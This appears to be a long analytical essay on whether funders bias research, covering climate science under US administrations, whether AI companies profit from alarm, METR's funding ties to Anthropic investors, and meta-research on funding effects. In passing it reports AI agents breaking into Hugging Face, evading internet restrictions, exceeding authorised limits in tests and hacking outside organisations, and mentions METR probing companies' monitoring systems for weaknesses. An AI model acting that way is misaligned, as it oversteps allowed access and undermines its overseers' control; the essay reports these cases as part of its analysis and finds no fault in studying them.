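A critic who already knows what scientists concluded can easily invent a motive for it. The critic can say that scientists who agree with the government are pleasing their funder, and that those who disagree are protecting their budgets. A reader can avoid this mistake by working out what the payer wants from the payer's own words and conduct before looking at what the experts concluded.

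### The US government and the climate finding

In Henry Payne's version of the climate charge, the government wants evidence of warming in order to justify regulation. But presidents who resisted binding limits on emissions held office for about 15 of the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and a former oil lobbyist on his White House staff edited federal climate reports to make the science sound less certain. During Bush's presidency, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change raised its assessment that humans had caused most of the recent warming from "likely" (a chance above 66%) to "very likely" (above 90%). Many American scientists worked on both of the panel's reports that gave these judgements. However, career staff at NASA and the National Science Foundation still ran the grant programmes, and they may not have shared the president's wishes.

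The second Trump administration has gone much further. *Trump Is Attacking Climate Science. Scientists Are Fighting Back* (Zhao, 2026) summarises an account by Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. The administration dissolved the programme that coordinates federal climate research, dismissed about 400 contributors to the National Climate Assessment and took the earlier assessments off the internet. It withdrew the country from the international panel. It announced plans to dismantle the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". New executive orders require political appointees to approve grants. Kopp is a party to this dispute, but Vought's remark leaves little doubt that this payer wants less alarming conclusions about the climate.

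The administration also commissioned a climate report that supported its own position. In 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former head of a fracking company, asked five researchers to write it. All five had criticised mainstream climate science for years. In his foreword Wright complained that people are told "relentlessly" that fossil fuels pose an existential threat. The researchers accepted that carbon dioxide has a warming influence but argued that the damage would be smaller than most people believe.

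A funding argument against this report would be strong. The payer announced what he objected to and then chose authors who were likely to agree with him. The money need not have changed anyone's mind, because choosing those authors was enough to get the conclusion he wanted. But this would still be a debunking argument, which wouldn't show that the report was wrong. The scientists who answered the report also offered evidence that it was.

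Kerry Emanuel, a hurricane specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed the chapter on extreme weather, which states that the number of hurricanes striking the United States shows no significant trend since 1920. *Critique of Chapter 6 “Extreme Weather” in the DOE review* (Emanuel, 2025) agrees, but shows that this is weak evidence against a rise. Emanuel generated 10,000 artificial records of the same length, with about 2.2 landfalls a year and a built-in rise of 20%. Only about 12% showed a significant upward trend. With a built-in rise of 50%, the figure was still only 40%. A record without a significant trend is therefore almost as probable if landfalls have risen by a fifth as if they have not risen at all, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

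Emanuel also pointed out that scientists had never agreed that hurricanes would become more frequent. They had predicted heavier rain, a larger share of very strong storms and faster intensification, and he cites observations that support all three. The report dealt mostly with frequency. It included a graph of hurricanes and major hurricanes worldwide, neither of which shows a significant trend, but did not mention that the ratio between them does.

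More than 85 scientists, including Kopp, wrote a 450-page reply to the whole report within weeks. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, who helped to organise the reply, told a climate law conference in June 2026 that the administration had abandoned the report (Lesley Clark, *Climate researchers navigate ‘coordinated assault’ on attribution science*, E&E News, 2026).

The agreement does not seem to have changed. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 survey of earth scientists since the cuts. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, concluded in September 2025 that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. Speakers at the June conference said they would keep studying how warming worsens particular disasters, although a secretive opposition group was searching scientists' emails. The 85 people who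 wrote the reply were volunteers, so their views can't replace a survey, but scientists have not visibly moved toward the opposite view either.

This counts heavily against Rick Perry's version of the charge. If scientists had been altering data to please the payer, they would have had reason since 2025 to alter it the other way. It counts less against Rick Santorum's version, because scientists' jobs still depend on the problem even though the White House now denies it. On his view, the scientists wrote the 450 pages to defend their livelihoods. That could explain why so many people were eager to help, but not why Emanuel's calculation comes out as it does.

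The test has also had very little time to work. A paper published in 2026 often reports research funded by a 2022 grant. Senior scientists formed their views decades ago, and some probably expect a friendlier president in 2029. So the reversal could expose scientists who quickly adjust their results to suit a funder, but it would miss those whose judgement drifts over ten years.

Selection is even harder to test this way, because the people whom federal money brought into the field before 2025 are still in it. If earlier governments did favour believers, we would expect those believers to resist a hostile government, as they have. The new policy's effects on selection are still to come. Outside the conference sessions, Dessler and Justin Mankin of Dartmouth College said that the supply of newly trained scientists was at risk, and Mankin thought it had already gone. If political appointees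 approve the grants for long enough, the field could fill up with people who doubt the consensus. A survey in 2045 might then show less agreement even though nobody had changed their mind or learned anything new about the climate. A critic who thinks selection explains the agreement in 2021 would have to accept that selection could explain this decline too.

### Whether alarm pays AI companies

People disagree about which conclusion about AI risk benefits AI companies. The usual argument that they benefit from alarm draws on the economist Bruce Yandle. In 1983 he described how Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they profited when legal sellers had to close for the day. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI. In his version, the safety campaigners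 are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are company heads who want rules that keep competitors out.

Yandle's theory explains why a law passes, and he assumes the Baptists are sincere. They would have objected to Sunday drinking even without bootleggers. So even if the comparison fits AI perfectly, it does not show that company money produced the alarm. To show that, the company must both pay the expert and gain from what the expert says. Four of the eight prominent signatories of the 2023 extinction statement worked for AI companies, so they meet the first condition. Whether they meet the second depends on whether alarm benefits those companies.

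AI companies could profit from alarm about AI in several ways. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. If such a licence cost $20 million a year in tests and legal fees, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a start-up with $10 million in the bank could not. Brian Merchant argued that danger is also a form of advertising, and OpenAI drew a lot of attention in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2 on the grounds that people might misuse it. A company can also use alarm to present itself as the careful one. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". He also cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the company's staff were sincere but thought that it benefited from framing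 safety as a problem.

Alarm can also hurt companies. It invites regulation, and a plaintiff can quote a company's own warnings to show that it foresaw the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, lists what followed: a lawsuit from a legal advocacy group, a subpoena from California's attorney general, a Federal Trade Commission investigation that also covers Anthropic, and a Senate hearing. One viewer of the hearing reported that every senator wanted much harsher liability for developers, and that one asked whether to ban AI systems from improving themselves. Mowshowitz also quotes a poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. OpenAI's legal trouble came from what its agents did, so it is a poor measure of how much warnings hurt a company. The poll is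 better evidence, because warnings that make most of the public want less AI are poor advertising.

The companies' actions are a better guide to what they want than either list. California's SB 1047 was the first serious test. The bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic dangers in any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the state sue over serious harm. In August 2024, 15 months after Altman had asked for licences, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September.

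These positions fit the bootlegger theory badly. The $100 million threshold exempted small competitors, so the bill would have applied to the companies that supposedly wanted it, and most of them opposed it. In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a critic could reasonably see a commercial motive, because Anthropic already published much of what the law requires and so had lower compliance costs than some large rivals. In May 2026 OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois bill on transparency and auditing.

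Anthropic also gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes the industry super PAC Leading the Future. The gift is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company that wanted protection from rivals and a company that feared its own technology would both have reason to make it. Critics often treat it as proof of regulatory capture, and the company's defenders treat it as proof of conviction. The content of the rules Anthropic asks for is better evidence of its motives.

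Some of that content looks self-serving. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes a leaked draft bill from the company that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a deployment. When Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, criticised the bill, Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks circumstances forced several of the decisions. The draft bill is among the best evidence for the capture charge, because Anthropic would have used public worry about AI to obtain a single, fairly comfortable set of rules.

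The executive order of May 2026 points the other way, at least for the industry as a whole. It would have set up voluntary government testing of the most capable models before release, with 90 days for the tests. Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* reports that President Trump withdrew it about three hours before the signing, after Mark Zuckerberg, Musk and David Sacks had reportedly complained to him. Zuckerberg and Musk both run companies that can easily afford testing, so they would have benefited if such rules protected large developers from small ones. The same article argues that OpenAI and Anthropic want clear rules because uncertainty is bad for business. That interest in predictability doesn't depend on the public being afraid of AI.

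The companies have also given up sales. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and in late September it stopped more of its training after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A shelved model earns nothing, and fear of further lawsuits explains the decision at least as well as a wish to publicise how powerful the company's models are.

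AI companies have also acted in two ways that seem at odds with the advertising theory. When Anthropic's models hacked outside organisations, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retracted the letter. A firm that sold itself through fear would have had good reason to stress how dangerous the models were. Mowshowitz also says that the companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, which makes little sense if such talk sells the product. This second example is weaker evidence, because advertisers generally control what their staff say too.

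Whether an AI company profits from alarm therefore depends on the company and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, on the content of the warning. Meta has mostly wanted less alarm. Anthropic and OpenAI gain when people believe that AI will soon be extremely capable, that careful firms should build it and that one mild federal law should govern it. They lose when people believe that their present models are out of control or that everyone should stop building AI. So a reader has reason to discount an employee's claim that the next model will be astonishing, but the company's interests give no reason to discount the same employee's claim that it can't control the current one.

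### Donors who own shares in Anthropic

A philanthropist who fears AI but has no financial stake in it earns nothing by spreading that fear. He may well prefer grantees who share it, which would skew whose work gets funded, but he would presumably be relieved to learn that he was wrong. His position is different if his foundation also owns part of an AI company. That is the issue in the dispute over METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and reviews companies' claims about their safety.

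On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, naming METR as an example. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) alleges that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares sit in the Good Ventures Foundation, that they have grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that the organisations behind METR depend on this growth. He concludes that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He adds that the same money pays for an "AI Doom Machine" that includes the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not try to verify its allegations.

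The $7.7 billion looks like a ceiling. *Forbes*, as Protos reports, put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, and investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026:

0.008 × $965 billion = $7.72 billion

The true figure depends partly on when the shares were worth $500 million. Bass says early 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion. The holding would then have been 0.8% of the company, which fits his total. Protos dates the *Forbes* estimate to November 2025. Fortune (2026) puts the company's valuation before that winter's fundraising talks at $183 billion, and $500 million would have been only 0.27% of that. At the May 2026 valuation, 0.27% is worth about $2.6 billion. Later share issues would have reduced either percentage somewhat.

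Bass also claims that these shares make up most of the foundation's portfolio. The foundation's latest available tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion and does not list Anthropic by name. If that total included the shares at $500 million and the other assets have kept their value, even a holding of $7.7 billion would now be about 45% of the portfolio. That is less than he claims, but enough to make the foundation's future giving depend heavily on Anthropic.

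The next link, between the foundation and METR, is the weak one. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. (Protos doubles this to $142 million a year, which assumes that METR will raise as much in the next six months and that donors promised the money for immediate use.) On its website, METR thanks donors including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Audacious Project and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list does not name Moskovitz, Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but it does not rule them out, because it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which can pass on money from donors that METR does not name.

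The list does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. So there is a documented funding path from an Anthropic investor to METR, though he is not the investor Bass wrote about. Tallinn also signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. A pause would have lowered the value of his shares, so his politics conflict with his financial interest.

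Moskovitz answered that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him no personal benefit. This rules out the idea that he is getting rich from alarm, but he still has an interest, because a foundation with more money can do more of what its founders want. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. His correction is fair, but the connection remains because Good Ventures is Coefficient Giving's main source of money.

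METR says it has never taken money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. The rule used to be looser. In an earlier appeal, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from some company employees and was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The rule may soon matter more than Moskovitz's holdings, because Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune put that wealth at about $3.7 billion each, which makes the pledge worth roughly $21 billion. Safety groups without such a rule could end up with far closer ties to Anthropic than METR has.

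Some of the ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former head of Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had gone to work for Anthropic. A 2024 copy of his profile on METR's website discloses the marriage and a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* notes that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This objection is stronger than Bass's because it relies on a disclosure by METR rather than on tracing money through several foundations.

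Bass combines two charges against METR that imply different biases. If METR wants Anthropic's shares to rise, it would go easy on Anthropic. If it is part of an effort to spread alarm, it would exaggerate the dangers of every company's models, including Anthropic's. AI companies also give METR free use of their models for testing, and a fear of losing that access would lead it to go easy on every company that grants it.

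| What METR is biased towards | Its reviews of Anthropic | Its reviews of other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's share price | Lenient | Normal or harsh |
| Alarm about AI | Harsh | Harsh |
| Keeping its access to models | Lenient | Lenient |

The record does not fit any row neatly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI systems automating research. It found that a staff survey the company relied on provided "little evidence about the level of overall risk", and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. A lenient reviewer would not have made these criticisms. A second version, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, accounted for corrections that Anthropic planned to make and did not criticize how the company presented its evidence, though METR still wanted a larger and better-designed survey.

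METR has also tested the internal monitoring systems of both leading companies. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. A similar three-week test at OpenAI, which METR published in October with the research group Redwood Research, also found a number of them. The two summaries are similar, which is some evidence against favouritism, but they do not show how serious the weaknesses were.

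The overall verdicts are milder than the criticisms. A heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes one METR review as questioning the methodology of Anthropic's risk report while affirming that the risk is low. Someone who suspects METR of protecting Anthropic can cite that verdict, but it also counts against the claim that METR manufactures alarm. Bass could defend his theory by saying that METR plays down the danger from Anthropic and leaves the alarm to Tarbell, which acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. (Tarbell also publishes *Transformer*, and it says that donors do not control its reporting.) In that case, readers would need to discount only METR's reassurances about Anthropic and would have no reason to discount its warnings about AI in general as alarmist.

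The two charges imply the same bias only in measurements of capability. METR is best known for estimating how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete by itself. A high estimate alarms people who fear AI and pleases people who own shares in AI companies. If the shareholding has distorted METR's work, it is more likely to have inflated these estimates than to have led METR to invent stories of doom. Other laboratories can check the estimates by running the same tests.

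Anthropic can influence METR more directly by controlling its access than through Moskovitz's shares. Gyges objected that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, and agreed that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This removes one way of softening a bad review, but METR still depends on Anthropic to renew the arrangement.

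## Testing whether funding changes findings

A funder's interests indicate which findings a bias would favor, but not whether there is a bias. METR could have strong reasons to flatter Anthropic and still report its findings honestly. To test for bias, researchers compare studies with different funders. Medical researchers have done this for decades, and their results give some idea of how large a funding effect can be.

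### How to measure a funding effect

A team collects all the studies on a question that meet criteria set in advance. One group of readers records what each study found, with the authors' names and the funding statement blacked out. A second group records who paid for each study, without seeing the results, and the team then combines the two lists. The groups work separately because many conclusions are ambiguous, and a reader who knows that a soft-drink company paid for a study may well interpret "no clear link with weight gain" as an attempt to hide a link.

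The comparison itself is harder, because funders pay for different kinds of study. Suppose that trials favour a new drug 70% of the time when the alternative is a placebo and 40% of the time when it is an established drug, whoever pays. A company runs 80 of its 100 trials against a placebo, and a public funder runs only 20 of its 100 that way. The shares of favourable results are then:

company: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

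public funder: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%

Suppose a drug company's trials are 1.39 times as likely as other trials to favour its drug, although nobody has distorted a result. The gap disappears when researchers compare placebo trials only with other placebo trials. But the company may have chosen placebos because they were easy to beat, so the adjustment may remove part of the funding effect that critics object to. Careful researchers therefore report the gap before and after adjusting. The first figure includes any effect of funding on the choice of question, and the second is closer to its effect on the answers.

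The analysis needs a similar adjustment for papers that share an author. Someone who writes ten papers tends to use the same methods and reach similar conclusions throughout, so those papers are weaker evidence than ten papers by ten different people. Ideally the team would compare the same researcher's work with and without the funding, but few literatures are large enough for that.

The standard medical reference is a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. They pooled earlier comparisons of drug and device studies. Studies with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies of a drug were favourable, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that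 about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones were. The industry-sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks and were somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so a reader who checked only the methods would have missed the difference in results.

The figure from nutrition is much larger and much less certain. In 2007 Lenard Lesser and colleagues published a study of 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk, 111 of which declared their funding. Some members of the team classified the articles' conclusions, and others classified the funding. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high for articles funded entirely by industry as for those with no industry funding, with a confidence interval from 1.27 to 45.73. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*,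 describe industry-funded studies as seven times more likely to report favourable conclusions, which makes the common mistake of treating odds as probabilities. If favourable and unfavourable conclusions were equally common without industry money, an odds ratio of 7.61 would raise the favourable share from 50% to 88%, which is less than double.

Both benchmarks measure the effect of funding from companies with a product to sell, and both use studies without industry money as the comparison. That comparison makes sense for someone who suspects drug companies, but it doesn't help someone who suspects the government. A funding effect is a difference in findings between studies with different funders, and the difference alone doesn't show which findings are nearer the truth. Where one government pays for nearly all the research in a country, the only available comparison may be work done abroad.

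### Eighty-two papers on hurricanes

Climate science has had at least one test of this general kind. *Conflicts of Interest, Funding Support, and Author Affiliation in Peer-Reviewed Research* (Weinkle, Glover and colleagues, 2026) examined 82 articles, published between 1994 and 2023, on whether climate change affects the physical characteristics of hurricanes. It tested whether declared conflicts of interest, funding or the authors' employers predicted what an article found or recommended.

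The first part of the test failed because none of the 331 authors had declared a conflict, which left no declarations to compare with results. In fields such as bioscience, between 17% and 33% of authors declare conflicts, according to the team's preprint, a version posted before peer review. Those rates would have produced between 56 and 109 declarations. Jessica Weinkle accepts that climate scientists have fewer conflicts than clinical researchers, but she argues in *Let's talk about conflicts of interest in climate change research* that the true number is not zero. She had already argued in 2019 that insurers shape much of the research regulators use to judge hurricane risk. She doesn't think the missing declarations are malicious and mainly blames unclear rules. In a follow-up study, her team found that nearly all journals in the field have a disclosure policy, though some policies are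 clearer than others.

The missing declarations are a reason to want better disclosure, but they are very weak evidence of bias. An author with nothing to declare and an author who didn't realise that an advisory post counted would both have left the form blank.

The preprint also found that funding from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) was a significant predictor of an article finding a link between climate change and hurricanes. This was the result that critics noticed. Peer reviewers objected that only nine cases in the data had NGO funding and that seven of those shared an author, and the team dropped the result.

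A simple calculation shows why the objection was fatal. Suppose that half of all hurricane papers find a climate influence and that all nine NGO-funded papers did. (These figures are invented for the illustration.) If the nine papers were independent, the chance of that happening by luck would be

(1/2)⁹ = 1 in 512

But if one researcher's seven papers always agree with each other, there are only three independent results, and the chance is

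(1/2)³ = 1 in 8

That is no longer surprising, because the same author might have reached the same conclusions whoever funded the work. The NGOs might also have influenced that author, and dropping the result doesn't rule that out. Nine cases with so much overlap can't settle the question.

The claim had already spread by then. In *NGO Funding Promotes Climate Change and Corrupts Science*, the newsletter writer tucoschild presented the preprint as proof of "unbridled academic fraud" and passed on a guess that the NGOs' money had come from taxpayers. Isbell (2025), in *A Storm Brews over Credibility of Climate Studies*, repeated the NGO result on a Catholic campaign site in April 2025 and added that such conclusions suit the NGOs' strategic interests. The Western Journal's *Researchers Notice Very Special Item Missing from 82 Separate 'Climate Science' Studies* made a further error by reporting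 that zero of the 331 academics "who had conflicts of interest disclosed them", which wrongly implies that all 331 had conflicts. These writers were using the preprint and could not have known what peer review would remove, but anyone reading their articles now will find a result that its authors have withdrawn.

The published paper still reports some associations, including that the odds of an article making a policy recommendation were 5.44 times as high when its first author worked for a government. This could interest a critic of government science, but it concerns recommendations rather than findings about hurricanes. The paper's summary for general readers mentions "relationships between research outcomes and author affiliations", which is easy to read as a claim about findings.

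Two factors other than funding did predict whether an article found a climate influence. The odds were 17.2 times as high for articles published in 2016 or later, and they rose by 8% for each extra point of the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite it. Later articles may have found an influence more often because the storms, data, models or research fashions had changed, but the publication date alone can't show which. The link with impact factor might mean that prominent journals prefer positive results, which is a reasonable suspicion, but that would be a bias in publishing rather than an effect of funding.

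Weinkle says the study does not assess the strength of the evidence for a climate influence. Before it appeared, she told the Senate Budget Committee that climate change is "an important and serious international concern". Her complaint is mostly about insurers and financial firms that can use estimates of future risk, and it has little in common with Rick Perry's charge about grants. Even a large bias in hurricane research would not weaken the finding that humans are warming the planet, because that finding does not rest on hurricane research.

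### Gas money at university energy centres

The association is stronger in energy policy research, where the money comes from companies. In 2022 the economists Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp published a study of more than a million sentences from about 1,700 reports by university energy centres. They used software to score how favourably each sentence described an energy source. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on such funding were more neutral about gas and preferred solar and hydroelectric power.

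The software has no information about who paid for a report, so it can't rate a sentence more harshly because of its funder. But the million sentences come from a few dozen centres, and sentences from the same centre are not independent observations, much as seven papers by one author are not. Gas companies may also have given money to centres that already favoured gas. Separating this selection effect from persuasion would require reports from the same centres before and after they received the money.

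The study also measures tone, and a favourable description of gas can be accurate, since gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when it burns. The study is a fair reason to check a gas-funded centre's claims about gas. It is not evidence about whether public grants bias the measurement of warming, and the money in this case favoured a fossil fuel.

### Whether journals prefer large effects

A critic could say that the distortion happens later, when researchers and journals decide what to publish. Publication bias means that studies with striking results are more likely to be published than studies with dull ones. People often contrast two papers on climate research because one found publication bias and the other did not.

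Reckova and Irsova (2015), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Anthropogenic Climate Change*, looked at climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They collected 48 estimates from 16 studies, which ranged from 0.7°C to 10.4°C and averaged 3.27°C. They then plotted each estimate against its precision. Without bias, precise estimates should cluster around the true value and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on both sides, so that the plot looks like a funnel. In their plot the low side was almost empty. To test this formally, they fitted a line of roughly this form:

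estimate = *c* + *b* × standard error

Here *c* is the underlying sensitivity and *b* measures the bias. If researchers suppress low, imprecise estimates, the imprecise ones that remain will be high, and *b* will be positive. After correcting for this bias, Reckova and Irsova put most of the literature between 1.4°C and 2.3°C.

There is an innocent way to get the same pattern. Climate sensitivity is roughly a fixed quantity, about 3.7 watts per square metre, divided by the extra heat that the planet sheds for each degree of warming. Suppose that two teams measure that heat loss equally well, each to within 0.3. One gets 1.85 and the other gets 0.925:

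3.7 ÷ 1.85 = 2°C, with a lower limit of 3.7 ÷ 2.15 = 1.7°C

3.7 ÷ 0.925 = 4°C, with a lower limit of 3.7 ÷ 1.225 = 3.0°C

The lower margin is about 0.3°C for the first team and 1.0°C for the second. High estimates come with wide margins because of the division, even if nobody has hidden anything. Reckova and Irsova knew that lopsided margins could mislead them, so they included a term to test for this. They treat an insignificant result on that term as evidence that the asymmetry did not mislead them, but 16 studies are too few for that to be very reassuring. They also acknowledge that differences between studies can make a funnel lopsided.

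Even if their correction is right, it would not support the claim that scientists invented the warming. The concentration of carbon dioxide is now about 50% higher than before industrialisation. At 1.4°C to 2.3°C per doubling, that implies roughly 0.8°C to 1.3°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone. The correction would, however, make a large difference to how much warming to expect this century.

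Harlos, Edgell and Hollander (2016), in *No evidence of publication bias in climate change science*, had far more data, with 1,154 results from 120 articles. They looked for a gap in the funnel plot where small, statistically insignificant results should be, and found none. They also criticised Reckova and Irsova's sample as too small. But the articles they analysed were all about the effects of climate change on marine organisms, such as how more acidic water affects shellfish. In The Conversation, they asked whether the theory of climate change might rest on a biased selection of facts. Experiments on shellfish can't test that, because they take the warmer or more acidic water as given.

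Harlos and colleagues turned every negative effect into a positive one so that the two kinds would not cancel out. They could therefore see whether journals were hiding small effects, but not whether journals preferred bad news to good. This limitation matters for the charge of alarmism, because journals could have passed the test while publishing every large harm and suppressing every large benefit.

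They did find exaggeration elsewhere. Effects in the articles' abstracts were larger than those in the main text, and the gap was widest in the most prestigious journals:

| Journals | Average effect in the main text | Average effect in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Impact factor below 9 | 1.60 | 2.04 |
| Impact factor above 9 | 2.65 | 5.27 |

The effects are measured in standard deviations, so all of them are large. In leading journals, the effects reported in abstracts were about twice as large as those in the full articles. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited findings like these as a reason to re-examine the US government's climate assessments, including those behind its legal finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. A study of marine life is not enough to justify that, but it does give anyone assessing the literature a good reason to read past the abstract.

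The two studies therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different quantities in different literatures. Publication bias can be serious in work connected with the climate. Hardaker, Asanov and Bartoš (2025), in *No evidence for effectiveness of behavioral interventions to mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of how well campaigns and nudges persuade citizens to behave in greener ways. After adjusting for publication bias, they found no evidence that the interventions worked. But none of these studies compares funders. Journals also favour striking results in fields where nobody has accused the funders of anything, so a critic who blames grants would still need to show that the bias is worse when the grants come from a particular funder.

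### What studies of AI funding have measured

Research on AI funding has mostly measured the amount of funding and its reach. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and co-authors, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. About 12% of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also cited each other slightly more than expected.

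Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and found that 27.65% had at least one author with a company affiliation. By 2024 the figure was more than one in three. Gnewuch and Ruas looked at acknowledgements instead and found industry funding in only about 11% of papers in the same branch between 2018 and 2022. Much of the difference probably comes from salaries, which company employees may not acknowledge as funding.

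Neither team recorded what the papers found, so neither measured whether funding affected the findings. Most of the papers would be unsuitable anyway, because a typical conference paper reports, for example, that a new method translates text better than an old one, and takes no position on whether AI is dangerous. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a useful next step, which is to compare researchers' work before and after they join a company.

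*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing findings, but it argues from examples and does not pool results across studies. In one example, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, looked for benefits to users' well-being and accepted results with up to a 10% chance of arising by luck. Meta's joint studies with academics on the 2020 election used a much stricter standard. One of them found that leaving Facebook reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The probability of that result arising by luck was 1.5% before correction for the number of things tested and 7.6% afterwards. The researchers treated the result as insignificant, but it would have met the 10% threshold used in the well-being research.

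Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, but it should be done consistently. The standard method would miss this problem, because a blind reader would record "no significant effect" for the election study and have no reason to suspect that the result depended on the threshold. Anyone who tests for a funding effect in AI should therefore record the raw numbers as well as the conclusions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect companies to favour research that plays down harm. If they are right, company money would make AI research less alarming, the opposite of what Brian Merchant and David Sacks allege.

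Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI risk estimates by who funds the people making them. Even without such a measurement, critics often write as if philanthropic funding has been shown to affect the estimates, and defenders as if it has been shown not to.

### A test of the donors' influence

A simple survey would not settle whether funding changes findings. If grantees of Coefficient Giving put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and other AI researchers put it at 5%, a critic would say the funding caused the difference, and a defender would answer that people who are already worried apply for safety grants. A better study would start with everyone who applied for the grants, whether or not they received one.

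Every grantmaker turns down some applicants it nearly funded. They resemble the applicants who narrowly won grants, and most people in both groups presumably began with similar views about AI. The researchers would survey all applicants before the funding decisions and again two years later. An organisation with no money from the donor would have to run the survey and keep the answers confidential. The main outcome would be each applicant's estimate of the probability of human extinction or something equally bad by 2100. Everyone would get the same wording, since the answers to Katja Grace's survey varied with how the question was worded. Readers would also code the applicants' papers with names and funding statements removed.

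The analysis would adjust for each person's first estimate, field, seniority, employer and other grants. It would compare odds, because a move from 1% to 2% is as large a change of mind, proportionally, as a move from 10% to about 18%. Suppose the aim is to detect a doubling of the odds, which would take someone from 5% to 9.5%. The usual formula for the number of people in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

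*n* = 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

Here *s* is the spread of people's answers and *d* is the effect, both in natural logarithms of the odds. Doubling the odds makes *d* equal to 0.69. If *s* is about 2, which is a guess, the study needs roughly 130 people in each group. Adjusting for people's first estimates could reduce this to about 47, if their first and second answers correlate at 0.8.

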